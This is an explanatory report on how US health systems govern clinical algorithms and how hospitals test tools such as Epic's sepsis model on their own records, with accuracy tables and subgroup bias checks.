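Before it had a central committee, UW Health gave each algorithm its own working group, which tested the tool on local patients and won the support of the departments that would use it. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports that these groups were nimble, but nobody could see all the algorithms in use. UW Health then set up a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee to receive every proposal, and kept the working groups as subcommittees, one for each application. Clinicians, data scientists, and IT and operations staff sit on the committee, along with a law professor and staff from the diversity office. Liao and colleagues doubt that they could have justified such a committee before they had several tools to oversee, so a hospital with only two algorithms may reasonably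 start with something smaller.

Duke's program is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. It has subcommittees for regulation, for evaluation, and for implementation and monitoring, and their chairs also sit on the main committee. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists a biostatistician, the chief nursing information officer, a university lawyer and the head of the board that reviews research on patients among the members. Williams, Callcut and colleagues (2023), in *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E*, describe a similar mix at UC Davis, where the chief nursing informatics officer and the chief research informatics officer co-chair the committee.

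Stanford separates the assessment of AI models from the decision about them. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a data science team assesses whether models are fair, useful and reliable (a "FURM" assessment). An executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders then reads the reports at a monthly meeting. The data science team also builds and deploys tools, so it has a stake in the results, and the executives are a partial check on it. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, said in January 2026 that top executives sit in these committees themselves instead of waiting for someone to report back, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

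### Which tools the committee sees

Duke's rules are the broadest. Under Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including fixed rules taken from clinical guidelines or agreed by a group of doctors. Many hospitals wouldn't think of these fixed rules as AI. Stanford requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment. Its data science team can carry out the later parts of the assessment, which cover deployment and monitoring, for tools that are older than the team.

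UW Health's committee oversees algorithms connected to clinical care. These include sepsis and deterioration alerts and predictions of length of stay or bed capacity, but not a model that predicts whether a patient will pay. The committee doesn't necessarily review the AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and others have already measured its performance well. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

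The exemption saves time, but it is risky because FDA authorization does not replace a local test. Even a hospital that can't modify a tool can decline to use it. Duke's reviewers do look for local evidence on FDA-cleared algorithms, including results from a test environment and details of how staff have configured the product.

When a rule covers every tool, a committee can still apply it only to the tools it knows about. UW Health is confident that it catches large projects and algorithms built in-house, because its IT staff have to help install them. It also catches products that vendors openly sell as algorithms. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about an algorithm that arrives inside a broader product. So even a well-organized committee can miss an alert that comes with an EHR upgrade.

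### What the requester has to show

At UW Health the request form has two stages. The person proposing a tool answers some basic questions and then discusses the tool with the committee. If the committee wants to go further, it appoints a subcommittee with the expertise to complete the form. The committee approves a tool only after the form is complete. The subcommittee tests the algorithm on data from UW Health's own systems, and clinicians review the results. The subcommittee considers sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, as well as how often the alert would fire and how many patients staff would have to evaluate to find one case.

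The UC Davis committee first asks whether a proposal fits the organization's strategy, whether the affected departments support it, and how anyone will distinguish the tool's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. A sponsor without the departments' support has to rework the proposal. Members then consider safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence. They ask whether the developer tested the algorithm on similar patients, whether it performs at least as well as existing methods, and whether it remains accurate and well calibrated in vulnerable groups. For a product with FDA clearance, they look for later studies that support or contradict what the developer told the agency.

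Duke spreads its review over several checkpoints. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, divides the process into four phases, starting with tests on past data during development and then a silent trial. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist for tools on a faster track, lists evidence that reviewers may want before go-live:

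- results on live data, with conclusions about safety, effectiveness and fairness
- a check of the output against the charts of a small, representative group of patients
- an assessment of the harm that missed cases, false alarms or invented text could do
- a brief account of where the data come from and how much is missing
- training materials, screenshots and a fact sheet for users
- a monitoring plan that covers accuracy, fairness, effects on care and how much staff use the tool, says how often to check, and gives the criteria for updating or retiring it.

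At a later checkpoint, reviewers look at a monitoring report and decide whether the plan needs to change. It seems wise to set the criteria for retiring a tool before it goes into use, because once a department depends on it, staff will find reasons to keep it.

All four systems review some tools more closely than others, but not always according to risk. An outsider who knew only what a tool did would struggle to predict how closely any of the four would examine it. UC Davis places each tool in an international risk category, which rises with the seriousness of the patient's condition and with how directly the output drives treatment. Its committee then judges whether the tool is accurate enough for that level of risk, but Williams and colleagues give no minimum figures. Duke's fast-track checklist doesn't define which tools qualify for the fast track. UW Health has a shortened process for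 algorithms that were in use before its committee existed. Stanford ran only the ethics part of its assessment on a language model that drafted replies to patients' messages, because the team thought estimates of usefulness and cost were unnecessary before a pilot.

### Whether staff can act on the output

Stanford's data science team checks whether staff would have time to respond to an alert by simulating all the work that follows it. The team enters the model's accuracy, the number of patients each kind of staff member can see in a day, and the value or cost of each possible result, such as a correct flag or a missed case. The simulation program, APLUS, then estimates how much the hospital would benefit.

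Suppose a model flags 40 patients a week, of whom 10 have the disease. If nurses can test only 20 of the 40, they will find about five cases. If the hospital hires enough nurses to test all 40, they will find all 10. But if specialists can see only six new patients a week, four will join a waiting list every week. A more accurate model would save the nurses some work but would not shorten that list.

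Callahan and colleagues present a worked case on peripheral arterial disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. Doctors often find it late, and some patients lose a limb. The proposed model would estimate the chance that a patient aged 50 or over develops the disease within a year. A high score would prompt a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, followed by a specialist visit if needed.

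The team simulated three versions of the model with varying numbers of nurse appointments. A deep learning model did best at every level of nurse capacity, but beyond a certain point more nursing time didn't help because the specialists were fully booked. The team also compared alerts sent to doctors with a process run by nurses. If doctors were already tired of alerts, the nurse-led process was relatively useful even when few nurses were available. Stanford removed the capacity figures before publication, so other hospitals can't check the result, although they can copy the method.

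In the financial projection for the same tool, a significant part of the expected margin came from ankle tests on patients whom the model flagged but who turned out not to have the disease. A false alarm takes up a patient's time and causes worry, yet it can earn the hospital money. A high projected margin is therefore no evidence that a tool is accurate, and it could tempt a hospital to set the threshold too low. The ethics review found that most of the patients whom the model would screen were white, although one aim was to miss fewer cases among women and patients who aren't white. The executive committee approved the project, which Stanford expected to affect about 1,400 patients a year.

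### A proposal that the review stopped

Another Stanford team wanted to predict which patients with breast cancer, lung cancer or lymphoma were likely to make an unplanned visit to the emergency department. Nurses would contact those patients early to try to prevent the visit. The proposal would have affected about 700 patients a year.

The assessment found two problems. The plan required full-time nurses, but these three cancers make up only a small part of Stanford's cancer practice, so the plan was expensive for the number of patients it would reach. The ethics reviewers also worried that, because the model was trained on patients who had gone to the emergency department, it might direct nurses toward people who readily seek care and away from those who stay home when they are ill.

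The executive committee did not advance the proposal. Callahan and colleagues attribute this to the cost, and add that the result could change if the program included patients with other cancers. They don't mention poor accuracy. Even an excellent AUROC in a local validation would not have changed the decision, because the nurses were the expensive part of the plan.

Two other proposals also failed largely because of cost. A tool to spot a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year. A model for sepsis acquired in the hospital would have reached about 2,700. However, the projected cost of the cases it missed, such as longer stays, was so high relative to the benefit of those it caught that the model needed outside funding. The ethics reviewers also noted that nobody had tested the sepsis model in a clinical setting, and that it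 wasn't clear what a safety test for it would involve.

Callahan and colleagues say that a tool doesn't have to pay for itself to go ahead. But none of the three proposals that needed outside funding advanced, while two of the three that could support themselves did. The third self-supporting proposal, a tool that measures calcium in the heart's arteries from existing scans, would have reached about 5,800 patients, and the paper doesn't explain why it had not advanced. Six proposals are too few to prove a pattern, but money may well matter more than the policy suggests.

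### Who can say no, and how often they do

UC Davis's committee can refuse a tool or take one out of use, and decides which projects get help from the health system's statisticians. Stanford's executive committee recommends which projects receive computing resources, technical staff and money, and the IT department uses the assessments when it approves new systems. At Duke, reviewers can require a research protocol with ethics approval before a tool enters clinical use. Refusals are probably easier to enforce through control over staff and money than through a policy document, since few departments could install an algorithm without help from IT.

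Three of the systems have published counts of what happened.

| Health system | Tools considered | Approved or deployed | Not taken forward | Withdrawn after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health, to 2022 | Nine applications | Ten deployments | One | Two, no longer needed |
| Stanford, to early 2024 | Six | Two | Four | None reported |
| UC Davis, 2021–2023 | 20 | 14 | One | One, over fairness |

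UW Health has more deployments than applications, presumably because it counts new versions separately. Some of UC Davis's 14 approvals depended on a successful pilot, and the committee sent 11 of the 14 to data scientists and statisticians for closer examination. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke's program was managing 52 models. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* repeats the figure but doesn't give the number of refusals or withdrawals.

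These numbers don't show which committee is strictest. Stanford assesses proposals very early, sometimes before anyone has built the model, when a project is easy to stop. It also tells teams it turns down which changes might reverse the recommendation, so some of those projects may go ahead later. The one tool UW Health didn't deploy performed too poorly to use. UC Davis turned down only one proposal, because the departments involved didn't agree on it.

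Withdrawals are more revealing, since they show what a committee does about a tool that staff already rely on. UW Health withdrew two tools. One forecast busy days in an emergency department, which helped managers decide when to call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital put more doctors on every shift and no longer needed the forecast. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that were working properly, and they report no removals for errors or poor performance.

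They nevertheless offer the retirements, and the replacement of older versions by better ones, as proof that their monitoring works. These changes suggest that somebody was paying attention, but they don't show that the committee would notice if a sepsis alert had become less accurate without obvious signs. Among the withdrawals in the table, only UC Davis's followed doubts about the tool itself, and those were about whether its inputs were fair. Williams and colleagues don't report that the tool had harmed anyone.

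### What interviews reveal about other academic centers

Interview studies can reach hospitals that have not written up their own programs. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, summarize interviews at academic medical centers that found three patterns of governance: well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. Each center's resources and infrastructure shaped its pattern. Interviewees also warned that poorly evaluated models might already be putting patients at risk.

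The four systems above would surely count as well-defined, although UW Health's early working groups look more like the emerging kind. Under interpersonal governance, review depends on personal relationships. For example, an intensive-care doctor might ask a friend in the data team to review a new alert. The friend may review it well, but the next doctor may not know whom to ask, and the checks may stop when the friend changes jobs.

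Hussein and colleagues don't report how many people or centers took part, so their summary can't show how common each pattern is. It does help interpret the AHA's figures on accountability, because a hospital that names a committee may have one with checkpoints like Duke's or one that has barely met. Academic centers have more specialists than most hospitals, so if some of them rely on personal contacts, small community hospitals probably do so at least as often.

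The Health AI Partnership used interviews to map the decisions that a hospital faces when it adopts an AI tool. Callahan and colleagues drew on the resulting "key decision points," Duke's framework, and a blueprint from the Coalition for Health AI when they designed Stanford's assessments. The coalition later wrote the voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission. Stanford's team belongs to the coalition, and Michael Pencina, who helped found Duke's oversight committee, also co-founded the coalition. Given these ties, one would expect the programs and the national guidance to recommend much the same things, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the recommendations work.

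### How written frameworks compare with practice

A governance framework sets out who should review an algorithm and what they should do at each stage. Hussein and colleagues analyzed 29 articles that propose or discuss such frameworks, though they report 35 in their abstract. Sixteen of the 29 cover how to develop an algorithm, but only six cover how to evaluate and select one built elsewhere. Most hospitals need the opposite emphasis, because they buy far more algorithms than they build.

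There is also less advice on what to do after a tool goes live. El Arab and colleagues cite a review of 25 implementation frameworks, in which 84% dealt with planning but only 24% with improving a tool once it was in use. UW Health's practice is stronger here than most of the written advice, because its subcommittees keep meeting after a launch. Practice lags behind the advice on patient involvement. Published frameworks commonly recommend that patients join the governance committee, but neither Duke's membership list nor UC Davis's description of its members mentions any. Stanford interviews patient representatives during the ethics review but doesn't give them a vote.

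Two reviews from 2026 disagree about whether Duke's or UW Health's framework is better. Hussein and colleagues credit Duke's with covering all seven of the areas they looked for, and UW Health's with only three. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, scored 19 frameworks with an adapted checklist for health guidance, and gave UW Health's 53% and Duke's 47%. Hussein's team counted topics, while Alami's team also gave credit for explaining how to put the advice into practice. UW Health's framework earned six of the seven points for that explanation, and 17 of the 19 frameworks earned three or fewer.

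Alami and colleagues divided the scores into thirds and called the top third "high quality". UW Health's 53% put it in that group, which means only that it scored higher than most of the others. UW Health and Duke each got two out of seven points for the methods behind their frameworks. Neither review measured whether hospitals that follow a framework catch more faulty algorithms or have fewer injured patients.

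Hussein and colleagues think that existing frameworks suit large academic systems and leave smaller ones with few realistic steps. They propose a maturity model, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA), which grades a hospital from Level 1 ("Initial/Ad Hoc") to Level 5 ("Leading") in each of the seven areas. A hospital can then choose a target within its resources instead of comparing itself with Duke, which is more useful to a 60-bed hospital than another list of ideal practices. But the team derived the model from published recommendations, most of which came from well-resourced institutions, so a Level 4 grade is not evidence that a hospital protects patients better than one at Level 2.

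### Why insiders write the record

Papers in which hospitals describe their own committees are easy to distrust, because hospitals gain publications and prestige from good accounts and have strong reasons not to publish embarrassing ones. Liao and colleagues use "successful" to describe ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment, which leaves few outcomes that could count as failures.

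But only insiders could have written these accounts. An outside researcher at Stanford might have noticed the two projects that went ahead, but would have found almost no trace of the four that didn't. The reasons those four didn't go ahead were in financial projections, staff schedules and confidential reports, and Stanford withheld some of the figures even when its own staff published the case. Insiders also sometimes report things that don't flatter them. UW Health's admission that algorithms may escape its committee's review is more believable than its claims of success, because UW Health gained nothing by admitting it.

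This is a good reason for insiders to supply the evidence, but not for them alone to judge it. A hospital could publish a dated list of every request, with the decision and the main reason for it, and leave out prices and other confidential terms. Outside reviewers could then choose which cases to examine instead of relying on the hospital's selection. UC Davis has come closest to this with its count of 20 models, but the published approvals, refusal and withdrawal account for at most 16 of them, and what happened to the rest is unknown.

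## Tests on a hospital's own past records

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much can go wrong when hospitals test an algorithm on their own records. Researchers have tested it at more than a dozen hospitals, and many hospitals have since moved to a second version. The published AUROCs range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.92. Some of that spread reflects real differences between hospitals and between the two versions, but much of it comes from how analysts set up the test.

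### Setting up the test

Analysts first choose whose records to include. If they include everyone who came through the emergency department, the sample will contain many people with sprained ankles who went home within hours. Almost any sepsis score can distinguish those people from patients with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Analysts also need a rule for patients who already had sepsis on arrival, because no alert could have come in time for them.

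Then they have to define sepsis. A common choice is Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and organ failure. Analysts usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics, and the organ failure from a rise of at least two points on a scale called SOFA. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used the full SOFA scale, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter bedside version, but both call the result Sepsis-3. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy and warning time of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition.

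Because a sepsis score updates throughout a stay, analysts usually keep each patient's highest score from before the onset of sepsis, which mimics an alert that fires the first time the score passes the threshold. They also have to decide whether to count a score that appeared after a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

To set the threshold, analysts calculate the sensitivity, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the number of alerts per day at each possible cut-off, and the hospital picks a cut-off that produces no more alerts than its staff can handle. Calibration takes an extra step if the score isn't a probability. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model gives a number from 0 to 100 that rises with risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Analysts can group patients by score and calculate the share of each group that developed sepsis, so that clinicians know what a score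 of 30 means at their hospital. Finally, they repeat the calculations separately by age, sex, race and type of ward.

### Michigan's test of version 1

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis prediction model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They tested the model on about 38,500 hospitalizations at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and got an AUROC of 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's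 widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

For every 1,000 admissions, with sepsis in 6.6% of them, those rates work out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 22 ÷ 181, or 12%, so staff would assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Picking 181 patients at random would have found 12 cases, about ten fewer than the alert found. Among patients without an alert, 95% did not have sepsis, only slightly higher than the 93% among all patients.

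Whether catching 22 cases justifies 159 false alarms depends on how many needless assessments the hospital would accept to catch one more case. The break-even point is about seven (159 ÷ 22). If the hospital would accept ten, the false alarms offset about 16 of the 22 catches, leaving a net benefit of six cases per 1,000 admissions. If it would accept only five, it is better off without the alert. This calculation overstates the benefit because it assumes that staff would have missed all 22 patients without the alert. The Michigan team wrote that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

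Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer than 33% of cases, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC. Epic's objection is fairer if tuning means adjusting the model itself to local patients. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic also cited a preprint from UCHealth in Colorado, where the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use. Both results can be true, since a mediocre model may still be more accurate than the tool a hospital used before.

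Singh blamed the gap mainly on Epic's definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but considered its definition of little use to a hospital.

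### Scores that come after treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, another Michigan team (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate version 1 was without the scores that came too late to help. They used 77,582 hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis) as the sign that somebody had recognized the problem. They calculated this accuracy in three ways.

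| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows use the same software and alert threshold. A vendor that counted every score could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.87, even though many of the high scores came from patients who already met the definition of sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the definition.

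Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so its scores partly reflect what doctors have already decided. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they moved the cut-off back to the first order, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model had no access to orders, but its drop was still more than half as large as Epic's, presumably because less is known about a patient early in the stay.

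The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance. Half of the septic patients met the definition within five hours, while half of the others stayed for at least 86 hours. If the analysts kept the other patients' scores up to discharge, as they seem to have done, those patients had far longer to reach a high score. A lactate order is also imperfect evidence that a doctor suspected sepsis. The model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flagged before anyone acted, was only 20%. That figure is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on the patients without sepsis.

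According to the University of Michigan's news item on the 2021 test, the team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, but Kamran and colleagues write that the test counted scores up to the onset of sepsis. Their account fits the results better, since the 2021 AUROC of 0.63 almost matches the middle row of the table.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments. Version 1 of the model produced an alert in 7,183 of them, and 31% of those patients had sepsis. Within a six-hour window, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes. Another study, covered in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), compared the model with older sepsis scores. The model was more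 accurate at its highest thresholds, but it missed a larger share of cases and flagged patients later.

### The same algorithm at nine hospitals

Michigan is one large academic hospital, and its patients might have been unusually hard to score. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues published results from more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

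| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model performed below Epic's reported range at all nine hospitals. At hospital A, which had the most patients, it did little better than guessing.

Lyons's team found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The team suggested that sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients. That explanation is plausible, but the link with sepsis rates depends heavily on hospitals A and B. The other seven hospitals show no clear trend, and nine hospitals are too few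 to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or other illnesses.

If the network had tested the model only at hospital C, all nine hospitals could have told the AHA that the model had been evaluated, but nobody would have known how poorly it performed at hospital A.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022 without some of the features that critics had objected to. A hospital can retrain this version on its own records, which Epic calls localization. Ninety-five organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, according to Epic, while more than 100 still used version 1, so the older results still matter for many patients.

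Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model locally. The data come from the months just after version 2 went live, when version 1 was still running unseen in the background. For the comparison, they set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

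| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and this time the vendor's figures were fairly accurate. Counting only scores from before clinicians acted lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.03, so version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on decisions doctors have already made.

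Comparing these results with Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 would overstate the improvement, because Wong and colleagues included patients seen only in the emergency department and used a different definition of sepsis. On the encounters used to test version 2, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, reaching the top of the range Epic had originally claimed for it at one site. Version 2 did better at all four sites.

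The differences in threshold matter more to staff. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At that threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three systems would have caught more but had more false alarms. The system with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth than at OHSU.

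Alerts can affect the data collected after go-live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can help create the cases it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small. All four sites had used version 1 for alerts before the switch.

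Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by testing version 2 while it ran silently, without local retraining, at three hospitals near Boston. Their data cover 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of them with sepsis. Using each patient's highest score, they got an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% at a threshold of 25. When they tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

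Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires so that staff are interrupted less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell again, to 0.53. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the muting blocks the alerts closest to onset.

Wong and colleagues also analyzed individual scores and found much higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85, for sepsis within 12 hours. Local retraining may explain part of the difference, and the averaging by hour probably explains another part. Both high scores and sepsis are most common soon after arrival, which raises an AUROC that pools all hours but not one that compares patients at the same point in their stay. A hospital that uses the score once per stay, to put patients on a watchlist, can reasonably rely on the per-patient figure. If the alert interrupts nurses all day, the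 hourly figure is closer to what they will experience.

### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues gathered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, which together covered more than 2.3 million patients. They left out version 2 of the sepsis model because it had too few published tests.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
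| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 (single result) | – | 0.90 |

The Deterioration Index roughly matched Epic's figure, and so did the intensive-care tool in its only test. The sepsis, end-of-life and missed-appointment tools clearly fell short. Patel and colleagues also count the readmission tool as a failure because their confidence interval (0.68 to 0.73) lies below Epic's (0.73 to 0.74), though the two intervals touch as printed. Their pooled figure also includes a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients and a group receiving antibiotics at home, for whom the tool was no better than guessing. At three Duke hospitals, the tool scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76,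 close to Epic's figure.

The 0.65 figure for the sepsis model comes from only three studies, and nine of their 11 results come from Lyons's network. The other two come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods, so some patients are counted twice. The conclusion still holds, since none of the 11 results reached 0.76, but 0.65 is not a good prediction of how the model will perform at a hospital that hasn't tested it.

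Patel and colleagues make the same point with a statistic called I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain. It was at least 93% for all five tools with more than one study. In studies this large, even small differences exceed chance, so a high I² shows that hospitals differ, though possibly only slightly. The range of results is a better guide to the size of the differences. For the Deterioration Index, results range from 0.63 in 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 at one of seven hospitals compared in a single study.

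The Deterioration Index still produces many false alarms. In one large study, a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 6%. A higher threshold raised the PPV to 14% but caught only 24% of those patients. Most of the 22 studies did not report calibration, so Patel and colleagues could not judge whether the predicted risks were accurate.

### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

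The mix of patients probably explains much of the variation. On a cancer ward, fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts are common even without sepsis, so a score built on these signs is poor at identifying the patients who have it. Sepsis that begins in the hospital also seems harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where version 2 did worst.

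Differences in definition and timing account for much of the gap between Epic's claims and Michigan's results. They are a weaker explanation for the variation among the nine hospitals in Lyons's network, because one team analyzed them all.

Data mapping, which connects each of the algorithm's inputs to the right field in the local record, can fail without anyone noticing. If a laboratory files its lactate results under a name that the software doesn't look for, the software treats every lactate test as missing and still produces a score, with no error message. Analysts can catch this in a local test by checking how often each input is blank.

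Some results are missing because they come late. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of septic encounters at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42% of all septic encounters. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital with slow blood counts should still expect the software to miss more patients than the reported sensitivity implies.

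Algorithms can also learn cues about the hospital instead of the disease. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that the networks often did worse on images from hospitals outside the training data. The networks could also identify, almost perfectly, which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in another's, so a network could score well by recognizing the hospital system without learning much about what pneumonia looks like. A test on held-back images from the same hospitals would not reveal this, because the cue works there too.

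In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) recommend that even a department without data scientists test image-reading software on a representative set of its own scans, comparing the output with radiologists' readings or a stronger standard, such as pathology or follow-up imaging. The department should then break down the results by scanner, imaging protocol and care setting. For example, it might check whether a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs misses more of them on scans from the older of two CT machines.

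Awais and Rehman compare the result to an antibiogram, the chart that shows which antibiotics work against the bacteria found at a particular hospital. They argue for an approach and report no accuracy figures of their own. They also warn that a hospital that retrains a cleared image-reading algorithm will almost always need the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review.

### Checking for bias

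A subgroup check tests whether the algorithm makes more errors, or different kinds of errors, for some groups of patients. In the Boston test, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.84 for white patients, 0.85 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Tuttle and colleagues judged its performance similar across races, but the differences by age were much larger.

| Age | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
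|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

AUROC was highest for the youngest patients. But at the threshold of 25 used for every age group, the alert missed about two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis, and it went off for nearly a third of the oldest patients without sepsis. An audit for bias therefore has to compare each group's errors at the threshold in use.

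Wong and colleagues compared median scores and AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity at their four sites. Accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no sign that race or sex had a separate effect. They did not list sensitivity among the audit's measures, so they could have missed a problem like the one with young patients in Boston.

A subgroup check can also fail because the outcome being predicted is itself biased. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited the algorithm, mentioned earlier, that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, so a standard check against spending would have found little wrong. Obermeyer's team compared patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were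 sicker. Because less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated their need.

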